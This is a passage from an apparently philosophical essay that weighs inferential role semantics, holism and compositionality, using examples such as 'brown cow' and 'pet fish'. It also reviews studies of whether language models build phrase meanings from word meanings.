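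An inferential role theorist who accepts the analytic/synthetic distinction still has to explain it. An inference is analytic if the meanings of its words guarantee it, so explaining meanings by analytic inferences is circular. Inferential roles were also appealing partly because one could describe them as patterns of causes and effects, but Fodor and Lepore know of no causal account of analyticity. Block adds that there may be too few analytic inferences to distinguish the meanings of different words. "Cats are grown-up kittens" may be analytic, but so may "Dogs are grown-up puppies", which has the same structure. If we counted only such inferences, "cat" and "dog" might have the same role. Some defenders of privileged inferences therefore look for a different way to pick them out.

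Compositionality alone doesn't provide a general distinction between analytic and other inferences. It does seem to guarantee the inference from "brown cow" to "brown", if the meaning of "brown" is part of the meaning of "brown cow". Fodor and Lepore accept this and note that Quine said little about such cases. But the inference from "cow" to "animal" isn't guaranteed in the same way, because "animal" isn't part of the word "cow". It would be if "cow" abbreviated a longer phrase containing "animal", as "bachelor" might abbreviate "unmarried man". But then words would have definitions, which Quine's arguments threaten as much as they threaten analytic truths.

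### Dangerous if brown

Block rejects the second premise of the original argument. He uses the example that rattling snakes are dangerous, but his reply also works for cows. If the role of "cow" includes the inference to "dangerous if brown", then the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" follows from the roles of "brown" and "cow". Likewise, the role of "pet" can include the inference to "weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish".

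Fodor and Lepore anticipated this move. They say that we have to keep "dangerous if brown" out of the meaning of "cow" while leaving "animal" in, and that this requires the distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences that Quine attacked. A holist will ask why we have to keep "dangerous if brown" out. In their 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore answer that putting every inference into the meanings of words would make every inference analytic, which they call "perfectly mad".

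Block objects that this does not count against holism, since holists think all of a word's inferences contribute to its meaning. Fodor and Lepore also cannot dismiss the whole notion of analyticity as confused, because they accept that the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" is analytic. Block also uses cases like Putnam's duplicate planet to argue that an inference need not be analytic to help fix a role.

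Block seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. If everything a speaker believes shapes the roles of her words, then the roles of "brown" and "cow" already reflect what she believes about brown cows. But anyone who gives this reply is committed to holism, and so is open to the instability objection. Block himself says the real issue is how many inferences count toward meaning.

Full roles also compose only in a trivial way. Block suggests taking a sentence's role to be a pair of sets, one of the inferences to the sentence and one of the inferences from it. A word's role is then the collection of the roles of all the sentences that contain it, so we can find the role of "Water floats ships" by looking it up in the role of "water". This satisfies the definition of compositionality, but it doesn't explain how anyone understands a new sentence, because knowing a word's full role requires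 already knowing the role of every sentence that contains it.

Block accepts this. He distinguishes semantic compositionality, which requires only that some function exist, from psychosemantic compositionality, which concerns how people represent the meanings of words and use them to build the meanings of sentences. He says that only the second explains productivity and systematicity, and he leaves it to a separate theory. Other theories of meaning also need such a supplement. But Fodor and Lepore insisted on compositionality because it was supposed to explain productivity and systematicity, so his reply meets their stated requirement more than it serves their reason for imposing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model has psychosemantic compositionality.

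McCullagh, in *Do inferential roles compose?*, offers a version that a speaker with a finite memory could use. Her brain stores only finitely many beliefs at any moment, and she infers the others from those, so finitely many additions like "dangerous if brown" are enough. She may not need these additions if her language has the words "if" and "and". She can then accept "If something is brown and is a cow, it is dangerous", and the ordinary roles of "if" and "and" let her infer that a given brown cow is dangerous. This is a realistic description of how people reason, but it treats the belief about brown cows as a separate premise, as an opponent of holism would. The roles of "brown" and "cow" then determine the inference only if that belief counts as part of those roles.

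McCullagh also points out that we could equally add "dangerous if a cow" to the role of "brown" and leave the role of "cow" unchanged. He compares this to logic, where different sets of axioms can generate the same theorems. Both choices predict the same inferences from a speaker, but they give different accounts of what "cow" means to her, and her inferences don't favour either account.

### Recursive but not compositional

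Brandom rejects the first premise instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a holistic semantics is "not compositional" but can still be "fully recursive". On this view, an expression's meaning depends on the meanings of expressions one level of complexity below it, including expressions that are not its parts.

To see how this could work, suppose that the meaning of a simple sentence consists of which other simple sentences it rules out:

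| Sentence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Felix is a cat | Felix is a dog; Felix is a bird |
| Felix is a Siamese | Felix is a dog; Felix is a bird; Felix is a Persian |

Suppose a sentence's meaning is the set of sentences it rules out, and one sentence implies another if it rules out everything the other does. "Felix is a Siamese" then implies "Felix is a cat". Suppose also that "Felix is not a cat" rules out every sentence that implies "Felix is a cat", including "Felix is a Siamese". If people began to call certain birds Siamese as well, "Felix is a Siamese" would no longer rule out "Felix is a bird". It would therefore no longer imply "Felix is a cat", and "Felix is not a cat" would no longer rule it out. But "Felix is a cat" would still rule out the same two sentences, "Felix is a bird" and "Felix is not a cat". The negation's meaning would have changed, although the meaning of the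 sentence it negates had not, so a language with these rules isn't compositional. Still, anyone who knew what all the simple sentences mean could work out the meanings of their negations by a fixed rule.

Pagin and Westerståhl's point about computability allows for this kind of case. If speakers need only some way to compute the meanings of new sentences, Brandom's proposal may give them one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a compositional language might be easier to learn, but Fodor and Lepore need to show that our languages must be compositional.

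Brandom's proposal doesn't remove the problem about brown cows. The information that they are dangerous still has to come from the level below, for example from a rule that "brown", "cow" and "harmless" can't all be true of one thing. This rule is close to Block's "dangerous if brown" and raises the same question about which rules belong to the meanings of words. Brandom counts the inference from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon" as part of grasping the concepts of lightning and thunder. Fodor and Lepore answer that thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, not because of a rule of language. In their view, Brandom needs an analytic/synthetic distinction that he officially rejects.

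Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, also question Brandom's decision to start from whole sentences. They require an algorithm that computes the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words, but they deny that the word meanings must be recoverable from the sentence meaning. For example, "John loves Mary" would mean the same if "John" referred to Mary, "Mary" referred to John, and "loves" meant "is loved by". Brandom could reply that other sentences would change in meaning, since "John is a plumber" would now be about Mary. But we could reinterpret "is a plumber" to compensate, as in Putnam's argument about choosing referents.

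### Whether holism and compositionality conflict

Compositionality and holism seem compatible. Words could get their meanings from their relations to all other words, and sentences could then get theirs from the words. Similarly, the price of a basket of groceries is the sum of the prices of its items, even though the price of butter may depend on the price of margarine, and so on through the whole market.

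Whether inferential roles conflict with compositionality depends partly on what "compositional" means. Pelletier distinguishes two notions. On the building-block notion, a whole contains only material from its parts. On the functional notion, it may contain new material, as long as the same parts combined in the same way always yield the same result. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" violates the building-block notion but not necessarily the functional one. Within one person's language, a function could map the roles of "brown" and "cow" to a role for "brown cow" that includes the inference to "dangerous".

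This raises a doubt about the two-worlds proof, which assumes that the same function works in both worlds. If each speaker can have her own function, one can yield 90% and the other 0%. But if a function varies with opinions about cows, no one could learn it as a rule of English grammar. Someone who knew how adjectives combine with nouns still couldn't use such a function to work out the meaning of a new phrase.

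The functional notion is extremely weak. Pagin and Westerståhl show that a language without synonyms is automatically compositional in this sense, because it has no synonyms whose substitution could change the meaning of a whole expression. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a language in which "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" means that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" means that the skunk eats. These meanings follow no pattern, but they satisfy the functional definition. A strict holist can satisfy it just as easily, because on her view hardly any two words have exactly the same role.

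Pelletier reports that Peter Pagin, in a 1997 paper, looked for a reasonable interpretation of holism that would make it compatible with compositionality. Pelletier himself thinks that the two views really do divide theorists, so any definition that makes them compatible fails to capture their disagreement. In his view, they disagree about the direction of explanation. Compositionalists start with the meanings of words and use them to explain what sentences mean, whereas holists start with the whole language and use it to explain what words mean.

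On this account, the holist first explains what whole sentences mean and then derives the meanings of words from them. Block's theory does this, since he constructs the roles of words from the roles of sentences. But a speaker who knows what the words mean can still combine them to work out what a sentence means, without knowing how the theory derived the word meanings. The order in which a theory explains meanings needn't be the order in which a speaker works them out. Fodor and Lepore accept this. They think that language learning may well start from sentences, although what a sentence means depends on what its words mean. So holism and compositionality conflict only if each also claims to explain where meanings ultimately come from.

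### Meaning by degrees

Some cognitive scientists hoped to avoid the choice by treating analyticity as a matter of degree. The inference from "cow" to "animal" might be almost entirely analytic, the one from "cow" to "gives milk" somewhat less so, and the one from "brown cow" to "dangerous" hardly analytic at all. We would then need no sharp line between analytic and other inferences, and meanings would still consist mostly of the inferences that seem to matter.

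Fodor and Lepore think that if analyticity came in degrees, compositionality would too. They argue that, for an inferential role theorist, an inference is compositional exactly if it is analytic. If it is only 70% analytic, the meanings of the parts only partly guarantee it. But compositionality has to explain how people understand new sentences, and a partial guarantee seems to explain only how they "sort of" understand them. Fodor and Lepore ask what it could mean to say that "John loves Mary" sort of expresses the proposition that John loves Mary. The problem would be worse for long sentences. Suppose each word contributes 95% of what it should and the shortfalls multiply. A ten-word sentence would then convey about 60% of its meaning, and a twenty-word sentence about 36%. We can usually understand a twenty-word sentence much better than that.

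The shortfalls need not multiply, however. A theorist could treat the degrees as part of the meanings and combine them by an exact rule, just as weights can be added exactly although they come in degrees. If the inference from "cow" to "animal" has a degree of 0.95, the inference from "brown cow" to "animal" could have the same degree. This answers the claim that graded meanings can't compose, but it doesn't explain where the 0.95 comes from, or why "dangerous if brown" should get a lower number. Fodor and Lepore were right that, when they wrote, nobody had shown how to assign these degrees.

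### The success of truth-conditional semantics

Even if inferential roles can compose, linguists may have little reason to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jason Stanley's (2008) argument that theories based on truth conditions have achieved much more than theories based on inference. In a simple truth-conditional theory, the semantic value of "cow" is the set of all cows, and that of "brown" is the set of all brown things. "Brown cow" then stands for whatever belongs to both sets. "Most cows are brown" is true if more than half of all cows belong to the set of brown things.

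These rules work in both of the worlds described above. The set of cows and the set of brown things determine which ten animals are brown cows, although the percentages of dangerous cows and dangerous brown things didn't determine how many brown cows are dangerous. Neither word's meaning has to include anything about danger, whereas an inferential role theorist would first have to decide what to do about it.

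A record of success is evidence but not proof, and inferential theories may eventually match it. The successful theories also tend to assume the values of words. They explain how to combine the set of cows with the set of brown things, but not why the word "cow" stands for cows. And not every phrase works like "brown cow", since a decoy duck isn't a duck.

Compositionality is also a problem for atomists who hold that the meaning of a name is the person it refers to. On this view, "Lady Gaga" and "Stefani Germanotta" have the same meaning, so "Elaine expects to see Lady Gaga" should mean the same as "Elaine expects to see Stefani Germanotta". But if Elaine has bought a ticket without knowing the singer's real name, the first sentence seems true and the second false. An atomist could reply that such sentences are partly about the words or about ways of thinking of a person, but this brings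 back the kind of difference between "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" that inferential roles were supposed to explain. A two-factor theorist like Block can use reference to explain how words combine into sentences with truth conditions, and inferential roles to explain why Elaine would be surprised to learn who is on stage.

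## Whether language models build phrase meanings from word meanings

Language models can handle phrases that nobody has written before. If you ask one whether a tartan giraffe would be easy to spot in the snow, it will probably say yes. Fodor and Lepore would explain this ability in a person by compositionality, since she knows what the words mean and how English combines them. To find out whether the same explanation works for a model, researchers have to examine its internal processing as well as its answers.

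### Behaviour, parts and composition

Behaving systematically, being compositional and having reusable parts are distinct properties that are easy to confuse. A system has reusable parts if, for example, some internal state stands for Mary and recurs whenever the system processes a sentence about her.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has only four sentences, built from two names and one verb. Such a mind could store the sentences as a list. It would behave systematically, but no part of it would stand for Mary, one of the people named. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that compositionality doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. A computer could have separate symbols for John, Mary and loving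 but follow a program that never produces "Mary loves John". The language in which "cheap automobile" means an expensive car has reusable parts and systematic speakers, but it isn't compositional.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain why people are systematic. Anyone who can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire can also think that Bill introduced Claire to Ann. We would expect this if thoughts consist of symbols, because a mind that can build one of these thoughts has everything it needs to build the other. But a neural network need not represent Ann, Bill and Claire separately, so being a neural network doesn't explain why something can handle both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a system of symbols. In that case, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains, they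 thought psychologists should study the symbols and could ignore the network.

Paul Smolensky replied that a network can combine vectors in a way that preserves the parts. Suppose the vector for John is (1, 2) and the vector for Mary is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Smolensky's method also uses a vector for each role, say (0.6, 0.8) for the lover and (−0.8, 0.6) for the loved one. It multiplies each number in a person's vector by each number in their role's vector, which gives four products per person, and then adds the two sets of products. "John loves Mary" becomes (−1.8, 2.6, 0.4, 2.2), and "Mary loves John" becomes (1, 3, −1, 2). Every number depends on both people, but the vector for John can still be recovered from "John loves Mary" by using the lover's vector. Its dot product with (−1.8, 2.6) is 1 and with (0.4, 2.2) is 2, which gives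 (1, 2).

Smolensky conceded that a network needs a special design to work like this, but *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a wide range of networks developed representations of this form without one. The match was approximate, so the paper concludes that symbols help explain how networks work, but that they don't implement symbol systems exactly. Goodale and Mascarenhas would still ask what guarantees that a network is systematic. Demanding a guarantee seems too strict, since Aizawa's computer shows that having symbols doesn't guarantee systematicity either.

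### "Cow" in "brown cow"

In a transformer, "cow" has a different vector after "brown" than on its own. Suppose "cow" starts as (4, 0) and "brown" as (0, 2), and attention makes the new vector for "cow" from 75% of its old vector and 25% of the vector for "brown". The result is (3, 0.5). After "white", which starts as (0, −2), it would be (3, −0.5). The first number is the same in both phrases and the second depends on the colour, so the vector has a stable core with some added information. But if "toy" starts as (−8, 0), then "cow" becomes (1, 0) in "toy cow". Here the core has changed, which may be appropriate because a toy cow isn't a cow.

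In a model that processes text from left to right, "brown" has the same vector in "the brown cow" as in "the brown dog", so the noun's vector has to encode the combination.

These changes don't by themselves conflict with compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a word's standing meaning, which speakers know by convention, from its occasion meaning, which depends on the context. "Cut" arguably has different occasion meanings in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", because the two activities are different. A counterexample to compositionality would need a phrase whose meaning varies between contexts while the occasion meanings of all its words stay the same. One could compare a token's initial embedding to its standing meaning and its later vectors to its occasion meanings.

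In a sense, every transformer satisfies the weak, functional notion of compositionality. If a phrase is the whole input, its words' initial embeddings and their order determine all the vectors the model computes, because the weights are fixed. But the weights also contain whatever the model has learned about brown cows, and fine-tuning could teach it that brown cows are dangerous without changing the embedding of either word. A more informative question is whether words contribute much the same thing to every phrase. According to the encyclopedia, this is also closer to what the debate about neural networks was about.

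*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) found some evidence of a stable core in Qwen2.5-7B, though for variables in computer code rather than ordinary words. The experiment placed 26 variables, named a to z, in random pieces of code and recorded the model's activations wherever a variable appeared. Within the 30 dimensions that best distinguished the variables, all occurrences of one variable were close together, whatever the surrounding code. Selecting the dimensions this way makes the result less surprising.

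Even if "cow" had such a core, it wouldn't have to be an inferential role. It might only record which word the model has read, without encoding what can be inferred from that word. A researcher could replace the core of "cow" with that of "horse" while the model reads "The brown cow is in the field". If the model then infers that the animal can be ridden, but still infers that it is brown, the core at least controls some of the right inferences.

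### Predicting a phrase's vector from its words

In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) used four models that turn text into vectors. They tried to predict the vectors of 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore" and "hamstring", from the vectors of their parts. One method simply adds the two vectors. Another, regression, learns from examples how much weight to give each number in the two vectors. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the predicted and the real vectors. The last column compares the similarities for addition with those between random pairs of compounds, and ranges from 0 if the two sets of similarities have the same distribution to 1 if they don't overlap.

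| Model | Addition | Regression | Difference from random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

BERT's high similarities are weak evidence of compositionality, because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar. For the other three models, adding word vectors works surprisingly well. With Mistral's vectors, it worked equally well for 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough". Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture, not their training. But training on familiar phrases could teach a model a general way of combining words. BERT is also a transformer, so if that architecture were enough, BERT should show clear compositionality too.

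They also tested phrases like "red ball". For the Google and Mistral models, the vector for "red ball" was closer to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" than to the vector for "ball is red-colored". At face value, this favours a compositional reading, since "red" and "ball" seem to contribute much the same thing wherever they occur. But addition alone can't account for phrase meaning, because it gives "houseboat" and "boathouse" the same vector. A model also scores better on this measure if its vector for "hamstring" resembles those for "ham" and "string", even though those words have little to do with what "hamstring" means.

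Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, applied a similar test to 2,458 sentences, each labelled with what it mentions, such as a place, a cinema and a type of film. They estimated a vector for each label, then added these vectors to predict the average vector for a combination of labels they had left out. The predictions were better later in training and in deeper layers, but got worse again at the top of the model. Guo and colleagues think that older word vectors, which don't change with context, are too compositional to handle "hot dog", whereas transformers aren't compositional enough because they put no real limit on how context can change a word's representation.

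### Which animal is brown

"A brown cow and a white horse" contains the same words as "a white cow and a brown horse", so a model also has to keep track of which colour belongs to which animal. Researchers call this binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how models retrieve such pairs. In its example, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. Just before the model looks up the answer, the researchers replace one of its internal vectors with the corresponding vector from another run. In that run, Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves.

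The model's answer now shows what the vector stands for. The answer should be "jam" if the vector stands for the second place in the list, "ale" if it stands for Ann, and "pie" if it points directly to the answer from the other run. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. When they gave one of the models a list of 20 groups of three items instead of four pairs, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. A formula combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' probabilities.

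Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, examined what happens when bindings change. Their models read that box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, and that someone then swaps the contents of R and S. The models seemed to keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when they had to answer a question, rather than update their representation of the boxes right after the swap. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time. The full model got every answer right, and random sets of heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

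Models may also use cruder shortcuts. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that when a text describes someone removing an object, the model adds a tag that makes it less likely to name that object anywhere. If so, removing an apple from one box should make the model less likely to mention an apple in another box.

We would not expect a strictly compositional system to treat "Ann loves pie" differently when it comes second than when it comes tenth, since the sentence means the same in both positions. If the models answer systematically despite treating it differently, that supports Brandom's view that speakers need only some way of working out what new sentences mean, and makes compositionality look more negotiable than Fodor and Lepore claim. Fodor and Lepore could reply that the experiments show how a model finds an answer, not what its sentences mean. A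 shopkeeper may add small numbers in his head and large ones with a calculator, but "plus" means the same to him in both cases.

### New combinations

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a transformer trained on many tiny artificial languages. In each language, four words stand for coloured discs and three are instructions. For example, if "fep" means a blue disc and "blicket" means "repeat three times", then "fep blicket" means three blue discs. The model receives some examples and has to interpret a new string. One of the colour words never occurs with an instruction in the examples, so the model has to combine that word with an instruction for the first time.

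Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model had difficulty with rules only slightly different from those in its training. It also behaved unsystematically on many problems of the kind it was trained on. People managed Lake and Baroni's task without any such training. This is good evidence that the network hadn't learned a general way of combining words, but the network was trained from scratch on artificial languages, so the finding may not apply to models trained on trillions of words.

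Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested twelve larger models from four families on inferences in English. The inferences included that a new record is a record but an alleged thief may not be a thief, that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant isn't a small animal, and that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat isn't. The results were very uneven. On the question about coats and similar cases, accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%. Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100 on sentences like the one about the thief, but its instruction-tuned version scored only 18.

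Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on cases like the small elephant. On the measure Dhar and colleagues used, a model gets this score if it always gives the same answer and half of the correct answers are "yes". Those models' answers may not have depended on the question at all, so their scores are weak evidence about how they combine words.

Dhar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the models' activations, and these did better than chance in every family. They conclude that the models represent how adjectives and nouns combine but don't reliably use this information, though they acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use it at all. The classifiers may have learned to draw the inferences themselves. The models are also old and fairly small by the standards of late 2026, with at most 14 billion weights.

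### Pet fish

People consider guppies typical pet fish, but not typical pets or typical fish. Similarly, they think talking is characteristic of pet birds, but not of pets or of birds (*The Guppy Effect as Interference*, 2012). In *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025), Song, Lee and colleagues tested whether language models draw inferences of this kind. They call a property emergent if it applies to a phrase but to neither of its parts, such as "white" for "peeled apple", and cancelled if it applies to a part but not to the phrase, such as "crisp" for "rotten apple".

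In one study, GPT-4o judged 1,000 pairs of a phrase and a property. When the property was emergent, meaning that the phrase had it but its individual words did not, GPT-4o recognised that the phrase had it about 94% of the time. It also attributed the property to the phrase in about 30% of the cases where the phrase lacked it, so it over-attributed properties somewhat but was clearly not guessing. It was much worse at identifying where a property came from. Of the properties that a phrase had inherited from one of its words, it misclassified 60% as emergent. Overall it chose the right category 56% of the time, compared with 81% for people.

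Song and colleagues also asked models and students to think of emergent properties of phrases. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 100 how well each property fitted the phrase and each of its words. The score was the phrase's rating minus the higher of its words' ratings. Students scored 49 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 44. But the students' score counted only the best answer when several students had done the same sheet. When Song and colleagues likewise took the best of five answers from o1, it scored 61.

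Schapiro, Jagadish and Gladstone (2025) later compared 35 models with 75 people on related tasks in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*. Nearly every model scored higher than the people at finding associations and analogies between unrelated things and at blending them into something new. Blending was the hardest task for both models and people.

So language models draw inferences from two-word phrases that neither word supports on its own. This rules out the simplest account of a phrase's inferential role, on which the role of "pet fish" combines what follows from "pet" with what follows from "fish". But it doesn't show that the meaning of the phrase is more than the meanings of its words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a phrase's stereotype might not be compositional even if its truth conditions are. "Pet fish" could apply to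 exactly those things that are both pets and fish, even though most people think of something small in a bowl.

One could test this by telling a model that a millionaire keeps a tuna called Gerald as a pet, then asking whether Gerald is a pet fish and whether he weighs less than three ounces. If the model answers "yes" and then "no", it is applying the phrase based on the two words, even though it would normally predict that a pet fish is tiny.

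## The view that only some inferences fix meaning

If a model accepts the sentence "This tuna is a pet fish" but rejects "This tuna weighs less than three ounces", a molecularist can say that only the inference from "pet fish" to "fish" is part of the phrase's meaning.

This view would answer both the holism and compositionality objections. Two checkpoints could share the few inferences that fix the meaning of "cow" and still differ in others, such as those about seaweed. The inferences that fix the meanings of "brown" and "cow" could also determine the meaning of "brown cow", regardless of whether anyone thinks brown cows are dangerous. But it is hard to say which inferences fix meaning and why the others don't.

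### What a learner has to understand first

Dummett thought that holism makes it impossible to learn a language bit by bit. His alternative, as Pinto (2001) explains in *The Justification of Deduction*, sorts the sentences containing a word into two groups. For "fragile", the first group contains simple sentences like "This plate is fragile", and to understand these is to understand the word. The second contains sentences like "I'm afraid I forgot that it was fragile", which nobody can understand without already knowing the word. A child can therefore fully understand "fragile" before knowing what forgetting is.

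If the child first understands the simple sentences only as wholes, it isn't obvious how she learns what the word means from them. Pinto adopts Neil Tennant's answer that the child guesses how the sentences are put together. After hearing "This plate is fragile" and "This cup is fragile", she attributes what they have in common to the word they share. Once she has settled on a meaning, she can use it to understand new sentences. A holist will deny that she ever settles on one for good, since she may later hear that a ceasefire is fragile and have to reconsider.

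In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) objects that holism enters Dummett's theory "by the back door". A child who learns "fragile" from "This plate is fragile" also has to learn "plate" from other sentences, which contain further words, and so on. Dummett accepted that people have to learn some words in groups, such as colour words, or "father", "mother" and "child". But Havlík sees no way to determine how large such a group is, so it might be the whole language.

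This objection seems hasty. A child can learn "fragile" from sentences about cups or toys without ever hearing about plates, so "fragile" doesn't depend on "plate" in particular. It is harder to see how she could learn it without "break".

Dummett's argument has a weakness, because connections between meanings can help a learner. A child who knows the word "spoon" and assumes that different words mean different things can guess that "whisk" refers to the unfamiliar utensil next to a spoon. Gradual learning is a problem only for a holist who thinks that understanding one word requires understanding all the others.

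Havlík suggests that the unit of meaning for language models is a body of text large enough that adding more would not change the meanings of its words. On this proposal, Stein's novel was perhaps large enough for "know", which hardly changed when Grindrod and colleagues added Hemingway's story, but not for "glass". Because even "know" changed slightly, Havlík needs a standard for which changes to ignore.

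### "Mass" and "force"

Local holism is the view that meanings depend on one another within a cluster of words but not across clusters. It suits the terms of a scientific theory, such as "mass" and "force", which students learn together. Block mentions David Lewis's proposal to define such terms by their roles in the whole theory. Roughly, force is whatever accelerates things that have mass, and mass is whatever makes things harder for a force to accelerate. Neither definition is useful alone, but together with the rest of the theory they may pick out two quantities.

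The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn came to a similar view about changes of theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he thought translation between two theories fails for small groups of terms defined through one another, because the theories sort the same objects into conflicting categories. A follower of Newton and a follower of Einstein might then mean different things by "mass" and "momentum" while still meaning the same thing by unrelated words such as "Tuesday".

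Within a cluster, though, the instability objection is as strong as before. Papineau (1996) sets out the argument that two physicists who disagree about one law of motion mean different things by every term in it. This is a version of the three-step argument for holism, applied to a theory's assumptions, and he notes that most philosophers reject one of its premises. He also recommends tightening a definition when it is too imprecise to determine what the term refers to. If imprecision does no other harm, physicists needn't decide which laws about mass belong to the definition of "mass", as long as it is clear which quantity they are talking about.

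Local holism also gives only a partial answer to the compositionality objection. If "brown" and "cow" belong to different clusters, the belief that brown cows are dangerous connects two clusters and so doesn't help fix what the words mean. But "pet", "fish" and "tuna" could easily belong to the same cluster. The inference from "It is a pet fish" to "It is not a tuna" would then help fix what those words mean, and calling a pet tuna a "pet fish" would be a misuse of them.

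### Devitt's answer to Fodor and Lepore

Fodor and Lepore think that a position between atomism and holism is unstable, because anyone who says that some inferences fix meaning has no good reason to deny that all of them do. Devitt (1995) notes in *A Critique of the Case for Semantic Holism* that Fodor agrees with the holists on this point. Fodor avoids their conclusion, which he calls "a crazy doctrine", by denying that any inferences fix meaning. In a passage that Devitt (1995) quotes in *A Case for Semantic Localism*, Lepore and Fodor ask what could distinguish the inferences that fix meaning from the rest. They suggest that it might be their length, or "whether they are tokened on Tuesday" (thought or uttered on that day).

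Devitt defends molecularism, the view that only some inferences fix meaning, and he starts by separating meaning from knowledge. In *Precis of Coming to Our Senses* (Devitt 1997), he supposes that the meaning of "bachelor" consists partly of its link to "unmarried". "All bachelors are unmarried" is then true partly because of this link and partly because all unmarried people are unmarried. Calling the sentence analytic for this reason doesn't settle how anyone knows it or whether evidence could count against it. Devitt thinks that Quine refuted only the idea that some sentences are immune to evidence, which a molecularist doesn't need. A molecularist can also treat understanding a word as a skill, like riding a bicycle, which people can have without being able to describe it. If so, people and language models don't have to know which inferences fix the meanings of their words.

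Devitt answers the question about Tuesday by asking why we attribute meanings to people's words and thoughts at all. He says we do it to explain what people do and to learn about the world from what they think and say, and that a property of a word is a meaning if and only if it serves these purposes. If a driver shouts that there is a cow in the road, we can predict that she will brake, and we can slow down ourselves. To do either, we need to know that she is talking about a cow, but not what she thinks about methane.

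Devitt's main evidence is that we attribute beliefs about wheels both to engineers and to people who know nothing about machines, and beliefs about Cicero both to his friends and to people who read about him two thousand years later. These people draw very different inferences, so what they share can't be a large set of inferences. Yet the attributions help us explain and predict what people do. He adds that other fields also prefer properties that depend on only a few relations. If being a capitalist depended on every relation in the world economy, economists would need a new concept for each moment, and they couldn't compare one country with another.

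This is a good argument against holism, and usefulness in explanation is a much better criterion for choosing which inferences fix meaning than an arbitrary one such as length. The argument supports molecularism less well, because Fodor can accept all of it. Perhaps the engineer and the person who knows nothing about machines share no meaning-fixing inferences about wheels, and their words merely refer to the same things. Devitt thinks that some meanings consist of a causal relation to a thing, though he expects that many others involve inferences.

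The criterion is also unclear about which inferences count. A model's connection between seaweed and lower emissions helps explain why it advises a farmer to buy seaweed. Devitt could reply that a meaning has to be general, and that if we counted this inference, we couldn't say what the model shares with everyone who has never heard of the seaweed. That seems right, but generality comes in degrees. Nearly everyone infers "animal" from "cow", most people infer "gives milk", and fewer infer "has four stomach compartments". Devitt allows a word to have several meanings for different purposes, so he could accept more than one cut-off. He would then have to say which of these meanings two models need to share in order to disagree about cows. Reference seems to be enough for that, as it was in the case of *Tyrannosaurus*.

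### Ten clusters of ten

Clusters limit how many terms a change in meaning can affect. If a language has 100 terms in ten clusters of ten, and each term's meaning depends only on the other terms in its cluster, a change in one term affects 9 others. If all 100 terms formed a single cluster, it would affect 99.

Clusters in a real language are connected to each other. "Mass" is connected to "weight", "weight" to "pound" and "pound" to "price", so three links lead from physics to shopping. In the imaginary language, each of the ten clusters contains 45 pairs of terms, which makes 450 links within clusters. Nine more links, 2% of the new total of 459, join the clusters in a chain. If dependence runs both ways along every link, and every change passes along it, a change to any term then affects the other 99, as it did before the terms were grouped into clusters.

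Dummett would object that dependence often runs only one way. For example, "I forgot that it was fragile" depends on "fragile", but not the other way around. If each cluster in the chain depends on the one before it but not on the one after it, changing a term in the last cluster affects 9 other terms and changing a term in the first affects 99. The average is 54. This is better than holism, especially if people seldom change their use of the most basic words. But if the first cluster also depended on the last, the average would rise to 99.

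The remaining possibility is that weak links don't count. Suppose that dependence runs both ways again, that a change passes in full to every term in its own cluster, and that each link between clusters passes on a tenth of it. A change of size 1 in the first cluster becomes a change of 0.1 in the second, 0.01 in the third and so on. The number of terms affected depends on the smallest change that counts as a change of meaning:

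| Smallest change that counts | Other terms affected |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.005 | 29 |
| Any change at all | 99 |

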